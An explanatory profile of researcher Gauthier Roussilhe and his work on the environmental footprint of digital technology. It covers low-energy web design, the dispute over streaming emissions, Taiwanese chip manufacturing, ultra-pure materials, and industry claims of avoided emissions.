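# Gauthier Roussilhe: from design practice to research on the environmental effects of digital technology

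## From a design studio to websites built on an energy budget

Gauthier Roussilhe is a French researcher who studies the environmental effects of digitalisation, the spread of digital equipment and services into activities that people used to carry out with fewer of them or none. He came to the subject from design. According to TodaysArt's *Gauthier Roussilhe* (2017), a festival biography, he co-directed a studio called FLAIR for four years before he went back to research and study. Issue's *Gauthier Roussilhe*, an author page in the journal of the Geneva art school HEAD, also mentions nothing before FLAIR, and neither biography names a school where he trained.

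Roussilhe's documentary on the ethics of design came out in 2017. In 2019 he published a guide to low-energy websites and helped The Shift Project, a Paris think tank, with its work on online video. In 2020 he published an academic article on digital tools suited to a particular place. Since then he has worked on a doctorate at RMIT University in Australia, including research on chip manufacturing in Taiwan, and on studies for ADEME, the French public agency for the ecological transition. *Les impacts environnementaux du numérique* (Roussilhe, 2025), the slides of a talk he gave on 20 June, lists him as a doctoral student at RMIT, an expert analyst at Hubblo (a French firm that assesses digital technology's environmental effects) and a lecturer at Sciences Po in Paris. On his home page, *Exploring possible digital ecosystems in a sustainable world*, he tells prospective clients that he may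 advise them not to digitalise.

### Footprints and knock-on effects

An environmental footprint is the sum of the emissions, energy, water and materials attributable to a product, a service or a whole sector. Researchers usually calculate it by life cycle assessment, which adds up the impacts from the extraction of raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. Roussilhe's slides take a navigation app as the example. Its direct effects are the impacts of the device, the networks and the servers, which make up its footprint. Its indirect effects are the changes it causes in other activities, mostly driving. The app shortens trips and replaces a paper road map. But people also make more trips because they are shorter, and this extra consumption, called the rebound effect, offsets part or all of the saving. The driver may also buy a phone holder for the dashboard, or spend the time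 and money saved on something else that pollutes.

In an invented example, a driver who burns 1,000 litres of fuel a year installs the app and then uses 5% less fuel per trip. If the number of trips stays the same, the driver saves 50 litres. If it rises by 3%, consumption is 1,000 × 0.95 × 1.03, or about 979 litres, and the saving falls to 21. The app's own footprint must also be subtracted. The result depends on the reference scenario, which is an estimate of how much fuel the driver would have burned without the app. When a company advertises avoided emissions, meaning the emissions its product supposedly prevents, it measures them against this kind of scenario, which nobody can observe.

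Roussilhe also distinguishes two ways of accounting for emissions, using a plane trip as an example. Attributional accounting divides the flight's emissions among the people on board. A consequential assessment estimates what changes because one more person buys a ticket. The change is very small in the short term, since the plane flies anyway, but it may be much larger in the long term if full planes lead the airline to add flights. The distinction matters for websites and video too, because a data network, like a plane, runs whether or not one more person uses it.

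Roussilhe estimates the world's digital footprint in 2020 at 1.54 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent (the unit that expresses all greenhouse gases as carbon dioxide), within a range of 1 to 2.2 billion, or 1.8 to 3.9% of world emissions. For France in 2022 he gives 29.5 million tonnes, or 4.4% of the national footprint, and 11% of the country's electricity consumption. An earlier count by ADEME and the telecoms regulator Arcep put the French figure for 2020 at 17 million tonnes, or 2.5%, according to the broadcasting regulator Arcom's *Étude de l'impact environnemental des usages audiovisuels en France* (2024). Both counts imply a national footprint of 670 to 680 million tonnes, so the difference comes entirely from the digital part, which is 74% larger in the later count. Digital emissions are unlikely to have grown that much in two years. More likely, the later count defines the sector more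 broadly. The total depends heavily on choices such as whether to include foreign data centres that serve French users.

### *Ethics for Design*

Roussilhe's time at FLAIR ended when he and his business partner split up. In We Make Money Not Art's *Can you design a website on a (very) limited energy budget?*, an interview from some time after July 2019, he says he felt a bit lost and set off around Europe to film other designers talking about their responsibilities. The film, *Ethics for Design* (2017), runs for 50 minutes and has twelve interviewees. They include James Williams, who spent ten years at Google and then co-founded a movement against attention-grabbing technology, and Nicolas Nova, a Geneva professor who later wrote with Roussilhe. The film cost 5,402 euros over six months. The team published the budget on its website, with a warning that it does not reflect real wages because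 some of them had worked for less than the usual rate or for nothing.

The website also describes the film's subject, which is how designers have to weigh their own economic survival against the client's financial interest and the user's well-being. The team wanted the profession to have an ethical code to help it do so, but Roussilhe came away with a different conclusion, that "ethics alone means nothing because it's a vector that leads to politics". The dilemma on the website already suggests this, because a designer who lives on a client's money cannot settle a conflict between the client and the user by conscience alone, and a code does not change who pays the designer or what they pay for.

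Roussilhe chose climate change as his political subject and wanted to know why designers were so bad at dealing with it. He thinks most of them work for an economic persona, a rational creature that optimises its exchanges to maximise happiness, though they believe they work for human beings. He would rather put people back into the ecosystem they belong to. Design, he argues, grew up when energy and materials seemed unlimited, and no designer, however experienced, can answer when asked to make a website for "3 watts an hour". (A watt is already a rate, so an energy limit would be in watt-hours.) He also complains that designers know about waste, pollution and social damage but treat them as failures of the system, while he sees them as part of how it works.

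Roussilhe bases these arguments on his own practice and reading, and offers no survey of designers to support them. His economic argument is also too hasty. He says that neoclassical theory cannot treat pollution as part of the economy because that would upset the equilibrium of price and demand, but the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such damage in 1920 so that prices would include it, and this idea has been standard in neoclassical economics ever since. Roussilhe's point about energy holds up better and needs no theory, since someone who has never seen a figure for a web page's energy use cannot design a page to meet one.

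### A limit in kilowatt-hours

Roussilhe turned that point into an exercise. In workshops for user-experience designers, who plan how a site or an app works for its users, he sets the budget in kilowatt-hours, whereas a client would set it in euros. Each element on the page uses part of that budget, so the designers have to decide whether it is worth including.

One workshop was with the Low-tech Lab, a French non-profit group that documents simple techniques and wanted help with its website. They opened the homepage with a browser add-on that estimates the impact of browsing. Loading the page took 8 megabytes, half of it for a small embedded Facebook timeline, which also let Facebook track visitors. Roussilhe recommends replacing such widgets with a line of text and a link, which would reduce the page to about 4 megabytes. The page would lose its live feed, but visitors could still reach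 it with a click.

Designers usually embed Google Maps, which Roussilhe calls a "non-choice" because they never have to think about what the map is for. On a tight energy budget, the designer picks the scale that suits what the visitor is looking for and draws a map of that place only. The designer also lowers the resolution of images. Roussilhe compares the whole job to insulating a house. In his view, most websites are *passoires thermiques*, the French term for homes that leak heat, and the designer has to find the leaks.

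He also claims, more broadly, that common problems of web design such as addiction and loss of privacy fade away once energy is scarce. The Facebook timeline supports his claim about privacy, because trackers add to a page's data. The claim is less convincing for addiction, since an endless feed of short text messages uses very little data and can still keep people scrolling all evening.

He had first tried the approach on his own website, and he described the process in his guide. No Tech Magazine's *Another Day, Another Low-tech Website* (2019) explains how it worked. He modelled the site on the solar-powered website of *Low-tech Magazine*, whose server is in Barcelona. He wrote his pages in Kirby, a program for managing web content that is about as easy to use as the better-known WordPress, and then converted them into a static site, which the server sends out as finished pages instead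 of assembling them for each visitor. The site became ten times lighter and the average page more than three times lighter. He also cut the weight of his videos on Vimeo and YouTube by three quarters. To his surprise, the limits made the site easier to use for people with old equipment, a slow connection or a disability. The reductions are all measured in bytes, so the claim that the site "consumes very little electricity" is an inference that depends on how one converts bytes into energy.

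In December 2019 Roussilhe took these ideas to the Chaos Communication Congress, a large annual gathering of hackers in Germany. In the abstract of *Framing digital industry into planetary limits*, he said he would contest two myths. One is dematerialisation, the belief that digital services have no physical impact. The other is the global village, the idea of a digital world without places. He proposed instead tools suited to the geography and infrastructure of the territory where they run.

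Nova and Roussilhe (2020) took up that second theme in *Du low-tech numérique aux numériques situés*. They begin by observing that digital designers had adopted the word "low-tech" without defining it. They then go through the projects that designers kept citing: a computer in a plastic jerrycan that can be used as a server in Côte d'Ivoire or Algeria, a 6-kilobyte WordPress theme, and new games for old consoles. In Cuba, couriers bring films and software to people's homes on hard disks every week. In parts of Africa and India, vehicles with a small computer on board collect messages in villages and put them online when they reach a town.

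The two authors argue that "low-tech" fits these cases badly because it implies a simple opposition to "high-tech". A project may use little energy but new components, or old components and a lot of ingenuity. They add that what Western designers imagine as a low-tech future is ordinary life in much of the global South. They propose the term *numériques situés* instead, meaning digital tools situated in a place, which must meet three requirements. Such a tool makes its physical basis visible, as *Low-tech Magazine* does with a battery gauge on its pages. It suits its territory. A solar server in Barcelona, for example, depends on Catalan weather. Its designers also consider the whole Earth, since the mining, manufacture and emissions happen largely outside that territory. The article is a programme for designers, illustrated with cases the authors came across in their own work. They do not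 measure whether any of the projects lowers a footprint. The third requirement is the hardest to meet through web design, because choices such as image format do not change how chips are made in Asian factories.

### The dispute over streaming

Online video makes up nearly 60% of the world's data traffic, according to *Climate Crisis* (Efoui-Hess, 2019), a report by The Shift Project. Roussilhe had a modest part in this work. Maxime Efoui-Hess interviewed him as one of six experts and cites him on two proposals. One is to regulate addictive design, above all autoplay, which starts the next video automatically and which Roussilhe calls the main "bad pattern" of online video. The other is to price data by volume, with cheap subscriptions for people who accept a cap. Roussilhe also designed The Shift Project's *Carbonalyser*, a Firefox add-on that Richard Hanna programmed, and helped with a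 guide to making video files lighter. He told We Make Money Not Art that "we released a report", but Efoui-Hess is the report's author, and its positions should not be attributed to the interviewees, according to the foreword.

The report's best-known result is that online video caused emissions of more than 300 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2018, about as much as Spain emits. Efoui-Hess started from traffic volumes published by the network-equipment firms Cisco and Sandvine. He used a model called "1byte" to convert the volumes into electricity use in data centres and networks, and viewing time into electricity use in phones and laptops. He multiplied the electricity by a world average of 0.519 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour.

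Another figure soon spread more widely. In October 2019 a member of The Shift Project told the news agency AFP that watching half an hour of video causes 1.6 kilograms of emissions, as much as driving 6.28 kilometres. In *Factcheck*, George Kamiya (2020), then an analyst at the International Energy Agency, traced this to a mistake in units. The think tank had assumed a stream of 3 megabits per second but calculated with 3 megabytes, which is eight times as much, so an hour of video came to 10.8 gigabytes instead of 1.35. In June 2020 Efoui Hess and Geist (2020) admitted the error in *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?* Their corrected figures are 0.77 kilowatt-hours and 0.4 kilograms for an hour, or 0.2 kilograms for half an hour.

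They added, correctly, that the mistake changes the report's totals by only about 1%. The half-hour figure is calculated from viewing time, using the bitrate to work out the bytes, so the error multiplies the network's electricity by eight. The world total is calculated from the bytes, and the bitrate is used only to estimate viewing time, which affects only the devices' electricity, a tiny share in this model. They also insist that the wrong figure appears in none of their reports. This is true of the 1.6 kilograms, but the mistake behind it does appear in a footnote to the 2019 annex, which equates 3 megabits per second with 3 million bytes.

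Kamiya's revised estimate from November 2020, 0.077 kilowatt-hours and 36 grams for an hour of Netflix, is still roughly a tenth of The Shift Project's corrected values.

| Emissions for one hour of video | CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| The Shift Project, as quoted in 2019 | 3,200 g |
| The Shift Project, corrected June 2020 | 400 g |
| Kamiya, February 2020 | 82 g |
| Kamiya, November 2020 | 36 g |

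He calculates that the think tank overestimates the energy use of data centres by a factor of about 35 and that of networks by a factor of about 50. It underestimates the energy use of devices by a factor of about four, because the 1byte calculation leaves out televisions, which most people use to watch Netflix.

Efoui Hess and Geist had answered Kamiya's February version by pointing to its uncertainty, since his results span a factor of 32. But that span reflects different ways of watching, from a low-resolution video on a phone over wifi to a very high-resolution one over a mobile network, and is little guide to how well he knows the figure for any one of them. They also cited a 2014 study of American streaming that came close to their corrected figure. That study covers 2011, and networks have become far more efficient since, though, as they reply, video files have also grown. Their better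 argument concerns the energy used by the world's data centres, which Kamiya's agency put at 198 terawatt-hours in 2018, other groups at 300 or 400, and The Shift Project itself at 500.

They are wrong to call the report's own results undisputed. The figure of 300 million tonnes depends directly on the energy values per gigabyte that Kamiya rejects. Dividing that total by 0.519 kilograms per kilowatt-hour gives about 580 terawatt-hours for online video alone, while Kamiya estimates that all the world's data centres and transmission networks use about 450 terawatt-hours for every purpose. If his estimate is roughly right, the total is much too high, for reasons unrelated to the confusion of bits and bytes.

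Later French figures do not settle the matter, because their scope differs. Arcom (2024) estimates 52 grams for an hour of high-definition subscription video on a connected television. Kamiya's method gives about 4 grams for an hour in France, where most electricity is low-carbon. But he counts only the electricity, while Arcom also includes emissions from manufacturing the equipment, which France's low-carbon electricity does little to reduce.

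Kamiya's November revision also affects Roussilhe's energy budgets. In February he had calculated network electricity per gigabyte, but he switched to electricity per hour of viewing because newer research had found the per-gigabyte values unsuitable for heavy streams. Network equipment draws much of its power regardless of traffic. A budget for a web page, however, needs some conversion from bytes. With the network values that Kamiya found in The Shift Project's model, 0.15 to 0.88 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, loading the Low-tech Lab's 8-megabyte page uses between 1.2 and 7 watt-hours. With the more recent values that he used at first, 0.025 to 0.23, it uses between 0.2 and 1.8. Under a limit of 3 watt-hours, the same page could pass or fail depending on the source of the coefficient. The Facebook timeline is half the page's weight in every case, so the method still helps a designer find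 the heaviest elements, but the energy figures attached to them are uncertain.

In their 2020 article, Nova and Roussilhe acknowledged that designers use these measuring tools despite methodological problems, such as the disparity between estimates of the energy it takes to move a byte. They cited a 2014 review by Vlad Coroama and Lorenz Hilty on that disparity but did not propose a better coefficient. The accounting categories in Roussilhe's 2025 slides suggest why no single coefficient would be adequate. In the short term, a lighter page saves almost nothing in the network, because the equipment stays switched on. Over several years, lighter traffic might let operators put off buying new equipment, and the saving would then include the avoided manufacturing.

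## Doctoral research at RMIT: chip factories and ultra-pure materials

Before he turned to chip factories, Roussilhe had a different plan for his doctorate, which he described to We Make Money Not Art. He wanted to spend the first year in his own village, working with its inhabitants to map everything the village depends on, including energy, water, waste, soil, farming and cultural life. The map would fill a wall of the council chamber so that councillors could relate every political decision to it. Other places could copy the method. He would then go to China to test ideas of local autonomy against a globalised economy, and return to the village to imagine daily life there with less energy and fewer resources.

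The project then moved to digital technology itself. In the notes to his podcast *World Wide Waste*, Gerry McGovern writes that the doctorate aims to find out which digital infrastructures and services are compatible with a world stabilised at 2°C of warming. On his home page, Roussilhe describes it as a map of the environmental issues of digitalisation, from the extraction of materials to the end of a device's life. He still studies dependencies, but those of digital technology instead of a village. His two papers on chip manufacturing cover some of these dependencies, but not which services would be compatible with 2°C of warming.

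The home page also announces an article by Roussilhe and Aurélien Béranger on the deployment of telecom networks in rural France, *Sur le front de déploiement des infrastructures de télécommunication en zone rurale française*, for issue 14 of the social science journal *RESET*. Its subject is closer to that of the village project than are the subjects of the two chip papers, which rely on documents and statistics.

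Both chip papers list RMIT as his only affiliation, but his biographies vary. Issue's author page lists him as a doctoral student at RMIT and at the Centre de Recherche en Design, a design research centre attached to two French schools, ENS Saclay and ENSCI. The SICT doctoral school, where he gave a talk on avoided emissions, lists him as a PhD candidate from ENS Saclay and does not mention RMIT. A doctorate shared between the institutions would explain the differences, but none of these documents mentions one, nor a supervisor or thesis title. He was still a doctoral student in June 2025, according to his slides, and his September 2025 paper lists a student address at RMIT. No later source shows whether he has submitted the thesis or received the degree.

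### Sixteen manufacturers in Taiwan

Taiwan produces more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In *From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in?* (2022), Roussilhe and three colleagues asked whether the chip industry's growth is compatible with the government's climate plans. His co-authors, Thibault Pirson, Mathieu Xhonneux and David Bol, were at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium.

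They began with the directories of two industry associations, where they found 60 manufacturers of electronic components in Taiwan. About half published environmental data, 20 gave separate figures for their Taiwanese sites, and 16 had usable figures. They used the sustainability reports of these 16 companies to compile annual energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions from 2015 to 2020.

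The study focuses on the stage at which factories build circuits on silicon wafers. It leaves out mining, chip design and most of the later cutting, packaging and testing. It counts emissions from the factories and the power stations that supply them, but not from other suppliers, because its aim is to determine how the industry affects Taiwan's own total.

| Indicator for the 16 companies | Total growth | Growth per year |
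|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2015–2020 | 53.3% | 8.9% |
| All energy delivered to the sites, 2018–2020 | 18.4% | 8.8% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions, 2015–2020 | 43.3% | 7.5% |
| Water, 2015–2020 | 34.4% | 6.1% |

The row for all energy covers a shorter period because five companies did not report this figure before 2018. The row adds little, since electricity makes up more than 94% of the energy they use.

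Purchased energy, nearly all of it electricity, causes more than three quarters of the emissions. In 2020 Taiwan generated 45% of its electricity from coal and 36% from gas. Emissions still grew more slowly than electricity use, partly because the companies got better at destroying the fluorinated gases they use in manufacturing. These gases warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide does. At TSMC, the largest company, emissions from purchased energy rose by 72% and direct emissions by only 37%. At UMC, the second largest, direct emissions fell by 13%. Roussilhe and his co-authors expect further progress to be difficult and costly, since the latest equipment already destroys nearly 99% of these gases.

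The trends in the table largely reflect the expansion of TSMC, which accounts for about half of the sample's footprint. Its emissions grew by 10.2% a year, compared with 5% for the other fifteen companies together. Its water use more than doubled, to 70.6 million cubic metres, and this rise accounts for the whole net increase in the sample.

In 2020 the 16 companies used 10.8% of Taiwan's electricity and caused 6.6% of its emissions. According to Taipower, the national electricity supplier, the whole electronics industry used 18.7% of the electricity. No official figure exists for the industry's emissions, so the authors scaled up their sample's emissions in proportion to electricity use and estimated the industry's share at 11.7% of the national total. They acknowledge they could not check whether the remaining companies emit as much per kilowatt-hour.

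### What the companies' own figures can support

All these trends are based on data the companies reported themselves. The authors question the validity of this data because companies sometimes changed old figures in later reports.

The problem is smallest for electricity, because companies pay for it by the meter and Taipower publishes a total for the industry. The sample's consumption is 58% of that total, which is plausible for a group that includes the two largest manufacturers, although the comparison would not reveal an error by a single company. Emissions from power stations follow from the electricity figures. Direct emissions depend more on assumptions. A company that assumes its equipment destroys 99% of a gas, when it destroys 95%, will report only a fifth of what it releases. The water figures are the hardest to interpret, because companies rarely specify whether they are reporting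 tap water, recycled water or net consumption.

The electricity data are good enough to show that the footprint of these companies grew quickly, but the reason for the growth is harder to establish. Roussilhe and his co-authors plotted the three indicators on a graph with the number of integrated circuits made in Taiwan, setting every line to 100 in 2016. The lines rise together, and they call the footprint and the output "strongly correlated". They add that this suggests "the impossibility of an absolute decoupling", meaning that output cannot grow while the total footprint shrinks.

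The graph does not support so strong a conclusion. The paper gives no correlation coefficient for it, and one based on six yearly values would mean little, because almost any two quantities that grow steadily are correlated. The output line also covers all of Taiwan, while the footprint line covers 16 companies, some of which make LEDs. Output is measured by counting circuits, which treats a simple controller and a large processor as equal. The authors acknowledge that TSMC's reports are not detailed enough to tell how much of the growth in its energy use comes from higher volumes and how much from new technology or changing yields. They can still say that efficiency gains did not offset growth in those five years.

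### The argument about carbon lock-in

Taiwan planned to cut its emissions to half their 2005 level by 2050, or about 125 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Roussilhe and colleagues compared that limit with three projections for the 16 companies. If the companies' emissions stay at the 2020 level, they will take up about 15% of the limit. If they keep growing by 7.5% a year, they will increase almost ninefold by 2050 and exceed the limit for the whole island. For the middle projection, the researchers assumed growth of 3.5% a year, the rate an earlier study found for 2005 to 2016, and electricity that becomes 0.6% cleaner each year. The companies would then take up 37% of the limit.

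An improvement of 0.6% a year adds up to only 17% in three decades. This assumption largely determines the result because so much of the footprint comes from electricity. If the companies' energy use stayed at the 2020 level and Taiwan's electricity became carbon-free, their share of the limit would fall from 15% to between 3% and 4%. None of the three projections includes such a change.

The authors leave it out because they doubt that it will happen soon, mostly for geographical reasons. Taiwan is small and mountainous, and its people, factories and power stations are concentrated near the west coast. The government planned to close its nuclear plants, which supplied 11% of electricity in 2020. Renewable sources produced 15.1 terawatt-hours that year, while the electronics industry alone used 50.7. The government was counting on offshore wind, with a target of 5.7 gigawatts by 2025, but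 had installed only 0.13 by June 2021. These figures show how late Taiwan started, but they are weaker evidence about 2050, especially as offshore wind farms do not need the land that the island lacks.

Many Taiwanese regard the chip industry as a "silicon shield", believing that the United States has a reason to protect the island from China as long as the world depends on its chips. The state subsidises the industry heavily, and TSMC planned to invest up to 44 billion dollars in 2022. The newest chips also require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine patterns with light, which uses more than ten times as much energy as the older deep ultraviolet process. Roussilhe and his co-authors conclude that neither the state nor the companies can easily stop expanding, and that expansion will require more imported fossil fuel. They call this a carbon lock-in, meaning that institutions,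 companies and infrastructure together hold back low-carbon alternatives.

The study documents the dependence on chips and the shortage of clean electricity, but it offers less evidence that the industry holds back alternatives. TSMC says its use of renewable energy grew by 818% in five years, though renewables covered only 6.8% of its electricity in 2019. Roussilhe's remarks to McGovern about data centres in Ireland suggest how he might reply. He said a data centre can publish an excellent environmental report while using renewable electricity that other users then cannot have, which makes it "a zero-sum game". This is fair where the supply is more or less fixed. It would be wrong if TSMC's money paid for wind farms that nobody would otherwise build, and the study has no data on that.

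Water is a more local problem. The 16 companies use only 0.9% of Taiwan's water, against about 70% for agriculture, but they take it from a few reservoirs in densely populated areas. TSMC's factories in the Hsinchu Science Park use 10.3% of the daily supply from two of these reservoirs. After a year without typhoons caused a drought, the company had to rely on hundreds of water trucks. Roussilhe wrote a separate text on water and chips in Taiwan, which Cellard and Marquet (2025) list among their references in *Matérialités environnementales du numérique*.

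The authors write that limiting production or the number of factories would reduce the pressure but conflict with the government's economic aims. They think the European Union, which wants its own advanced chip factories, has more options. It could build them where electricity is already low-carbon and spread them out so that they do not all draw on the same water. But the need for qualified staff favours sites near large cities.

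### Purity counted in nines

The Taiwan study leaves out the companies that supply the chip factories with materials. Roussilhe then studied these suppliers in a project he conceived with Srinjoy Mitra of the University of Edinburgh. He did the data analysis, and Pirson and Bol were again co-authors. *Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual focus on mining gives an incomplete picture. A group of elements typical of digital equipment, including gallium, germanium, tantalum and the rare earths, made up only 0.77% of the value of everything mined in 2018, excluding coal. Chipmakers differ from other industries in how many elements they need and how pure these must be.

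Nobody publishes a list of purity requirements, so the authors built their own database. They took the list of elements from an earlier study and from scattered information published by the chipmakers Intel and TSMC. For purity, they searched the catalogues of companies that sell gases, metals and chemicals, then scientific articles and patents for each element, and filled gaps with government reports. Where they could, they compared the highest purity that chipmakers require with the highest they found in other industries.

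By their best estimate, chipmaking now uses more than 85% of all non-radioactive elements, or at least 68 of about 80. This includes substances that never end up in a chip, such as the neon in the lasers that print the circuits, and an element used in trace amounts counts the same as silicon. The figure is a good measure of how many supply chains the industry depends on, but it does not measure tonnage or environmental damage.

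Engineers express purity as a number of nines. A 2N material is 99% pure, and a 5N material is 99.999% pure, with one part of impurities in 100,000. Each additional nine cuts the impurities by a factor of ten, so they make up one part in a billion at 9N and one in a hundred billion at 11N. (The paper misprints some of these percentages, writing out 11N once with nine nines and once with ten.) High purity matters because a stray atom does more harm in a small transistor than in a large one.

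Silicon has the widest gap between what chipmakers need and what other industries use. Its purification takes three main steps.

| Product | Process | Purity | Remaining impurities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon metal | Carbothermic reduction of quartz | 98–99% | 1 or 2 parts in 100 |
| Polysilicon | Deposition in a Siemens reactor | 9N | 1 part in a billion |
| Single-crystal silicon | Czochralski process | 11N or more | 1 part in 100 billion, or less |

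Quartz is a compound of silicon and oxygen. In a furnace, carbon removes the oxygen and leaves silicon metal. Chemical plants then turn the metal into a gas, purify the gas and let silicon grow from it on heated rods. This removes all but about a ten-millionth of the impurities. The product, polysilicon, consists of many small crystals. In the Czochralski process, a manufacturer melts the polysilicon, dips a small seed crystal into the melt and slowly pulls the seed out, so that the silicon solidifies as a single large crystal, called an ingot. Saws cut the ingot into wafers.

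The paper attributes the last two nines to the Czochralski process, which uses a great deal of energy. But manufacturers would need this process even if the polysilicon were already pure enough, because it also lines up the atoms in one continuous crystal. The crucible that holds the melt adds a little oxygen to the silicon, so 11N can only refer to other impurities, such as metals.

### Why abundant quartz does not prevent a bottleneck

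Electronics used about 41,000 of the 4.1 million tonnes of quartz mined in 2019, or 1%, so ore is not scarce. But chipmakers need single-crystal wafers, which ordinary silicon cannot replace, and Roussilhe and colleagues count only 35 factories in the world that produce them. Fewer still can make the 300-millimetre wafers used for advanced chips. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, hold more than half of the market. If one of their factories stopped, mining more quartz would not replace the lost wafers.

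The authors see a second bottleneck one step earlier, because China produced more than 90% of polysilicon in 2023. This evidence is weaker because most polysilicon goes into solar panels, which tolerate more impurities, so China's share of the total does not show who makes the grade that chipmakers need. Polysilicon is also an exception to the authors' working assumption that suppliers of extremely pure materials work mainly for the chip industry. Even for wafers, concentration only shows where a shortage could start. To judge how likely one is, the authors would also have to know how much spare capacity and stock manufacturers have and how long a new factory takes to build.

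Higher purity does not always require an additional process. Gold bullion is 4N and electronics generally needs 5N, but refiners reach both with the same kind of electrolysis. Most of gold's environmental damage comes from mining, since a tonne of ore contains only about 3.5 grams. By contrast, producers refine commercial 2N aluminium to 4N by electrolysis, which uses about 13 megawatt-hours per tonne, and need a further separation to reach 5N. The number of nines is therefore a poor guide to environmental damage unless one knows how the supplier reaches that purity.

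The authors list several limits of their study. Chipmakers keep their recipes secret, so the list of elements is incomplete and shows little about what each one is for. Requirements vary between factories and between generations of chips. The catalogues and articles are hard to compare, some of the data are old, and for many elements they could not find reliable values for both chipmaking and other industries. They also do not calculate how much the extra purity adds to the energy and emissions of making a chip.

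Neon shows how hard that calculation would be. It makes up 90 to 98% of the gas in the deep ultraviolet lasers that print many chips, though newer extreme ultraviolet machines use hydrogen. Producers extract neon from air, usually in large plants that supply steelworks with oxygen, because extraction is profitable only at plants that make at least 800 tonnes of oxygen a day. In 2017, only 18 plants in the world could purify it. Roussilhe and his co-authors found no public life cycle data on the process and think that current assessments of chips probably overlook or underestimate it.

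They are right that chipmakers depend on steel for their neon, at least at current prices, but that alone does not make chips responsible for the steelworks' emissions. In attributional accounting, the chips' share depends on how one divides the air plant's impacts between oxygen for steel and neon for lasers. In a consequential assessment, a chipmaker's order for more neon probably leads to some extra purification but no extra steel, as long as existing plants still have unrecovered neon.

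## Testing the claim that digital technology cuts emissions elsewhere

The digital industry does not deny that chip factories, networks and data centres add to the footprint of digital technology, but maintains that its products save far more emissions in transport, buildings, factories and farms. The strongest version of the claim is that digital technology avoids ten tonnes of emissions for every tonne it emits. According to Roussilhe, Stéphane Richard, then head of the telecoms company Orange, made this claim on French radio in December 2020, and the consultancy Gartner and the World Economic Forum repeated it in 2022.

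Even a correct ratio would only be an average. Streaming a film adds to the footprint whether or not a delivery firm uses software to shorten its routes. If the ratio held for every new product, governments would have good reason to encourage digitalisation and little reason to worry about its footprint.

### Two reports that arrive at ten

One of the claim's two main sources is *#SMARTer2030*, a 2015 report by GeSI, an association of digital and telecoms companies, and the consultancy Accenture. It forecast that digital technology could avoid 12.08 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2030 while emitting 1.25 billion, a ratio of 9.7. GeSI's earlier reports, from 2008 and 2012, gave ratios of 5.5 and 7.2 for 2020. The ratio rose mainly because the expected savings grew by more than half, from 7.8 billion tonnes to 12.08 billion.

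The other source is GSMA's *The Enablement Effect* (2019), which the Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy, prepared for the association of mobile operators. It estimates that mobile technology avoided 2,135 million tonnes of emissions in 2018, against 220 million tonnes emitted, a ratio of almost ten to one. Four years earlier, the Carbon Trust's *Global growth in mobile communications technology has a positive impact* had put the ratio at about five to one for the United States and Europe.

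The GeSI report describes the emissions that the whole digital sector could save in a future year if the world adopted its solutions, while the GSMA report describes what mobile technology alone has supposedly saved already. Neither supports the popular claim that digital technology as a whole already avoids ten tonnes of emissions for each tonne it emits.

GeSI's ratio is also too high by its own account. GeSI explains in a footnote that 1.8 billion tonnes of the savings come from connecting renewable energy to the grid, and that its reference scenario, the UN climate panel's forecast, already includes them. Without them, the saving is 10.3 billion tonnes and the ratio is about 8.

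A larger problem with GSMA's ratio is that its denominator, 220 million tonnes, covers only mobile networks, handsets and the operators' own data centres. It leaves out computers, fixed networks and other companies' data centres, although a video call often needs all of these. In *Analyse des affirmations d'impacts positifs de la numérisation sur le climat*, a talk to doctoral students, Roussilhe (2021) divided GSMA's savings by the footprint of the whole digital sector, about 1,100 million tonnes, and got a ratio of 2 to 1.

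The Carbon Trust anticipated this objection. It found no reliable way to divide a saving among several technologies, so it credited the whole saving to every technology the service needs to work. Under this rule, the phone maker, the network operator and the cloud company can each claim the same avoided car trip. The Carbon Trust considers this harmless as long as nobody adds the claims together. But GSMA divides a saving that several industries produce by the footprint of only one of them, which inflates the ratio even if nobody adds the claims. Roussilhe's version understates the ratio, because it divides by the whole sector's footprint, which includes games consoles, office computers and much else for which GSMA claimed no savings. If GSMA's savings were right, a fair ratio would lie between 2 and 10.

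### How home sharing came to save 221 million tonnes

Roussilhe's best-known criticism concerns GSMA's claim that smartphones save 221.5 million tonnes of emissions because people use them to book rooms in private homes, through services such as Airbnb, instead of hotels. Roussilhe reconstructs the figure as 56.2 kilograms per smartphone multiplied by 3.94 billion users.

The Carbon Trust calculated the kilograms saved by multiplying the number of survey respondents who used home sharing by the nights they spent in shared homes each year, the emissions of a hotel night, and the percentage saved by staying in a home. It then divided the result by the total number of respondents, which spreads the saving over all smartphone users.

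The survey consisted of 6,115 online interviews in seven countries during two weeks of October 2019. Britain represented all of Europe, and South Africa represented all of Africa and the Middle East. The percentages saved, 61% in the United States and 89% in Europe, come from a study that Airbnb commissioned in 2014, based on the answers of 8,000 hosts and guests. The Carbon Trust had no data for the rest of the world and assumed 50%, which it considered cautious.

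GSMA's tables show that this last assumption matters most. The number of users in the table below is the regional saving divided by the saving per smartphone.

| Region | Saving per smartphone | Implied users | Total saving | Assumed cut compared with a hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 85.7 kg | 1.70 billion | 146.0 Mt | 50% |
| Middle East and Africa | 81.9 kg | 0.43 billion | 34.9 Mt | 50% |
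| Europe | 53.7 kg | 0.46 billion | 24.8 Mt | 89% |
| Latin America | 31.7 kg | 0.26 billion | 8.2 Mt | 50% |
| Northern America | 27.9 kg | 0.28 billion | 7.8 Mt | 61% |

The regions add up to about 3.1 billion users, but Roussilhe uses 3.94 billion, which he probably got by dividing the total by 56.2 kilograms. That figure is a simple average of the five regional values, so it gives Latin America as much weight as Asia. His multiplication therefore gives the right total but doesn't show how the Carbon Trust reached it. He also overstates the importance of the Airbnb study, because its percentages affect only 15% of the saving, and the other 85% depends on the assumed 50%.

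The reference scenario is a more serious weakness. The interviewers asked how often people used home sharing, but the calculation counts every shared night as a hotel night avoided, with no data on where people would otherwise have slept. Someone who would have stayed with friends or at home avoids no hotel emissions, and a cheap room may prompt an extra flight. GSMA also converts the saving into 436 terawatt-hours of energy a year, close to France's entire electricity consumption, which Roussilhe puts at about 470.

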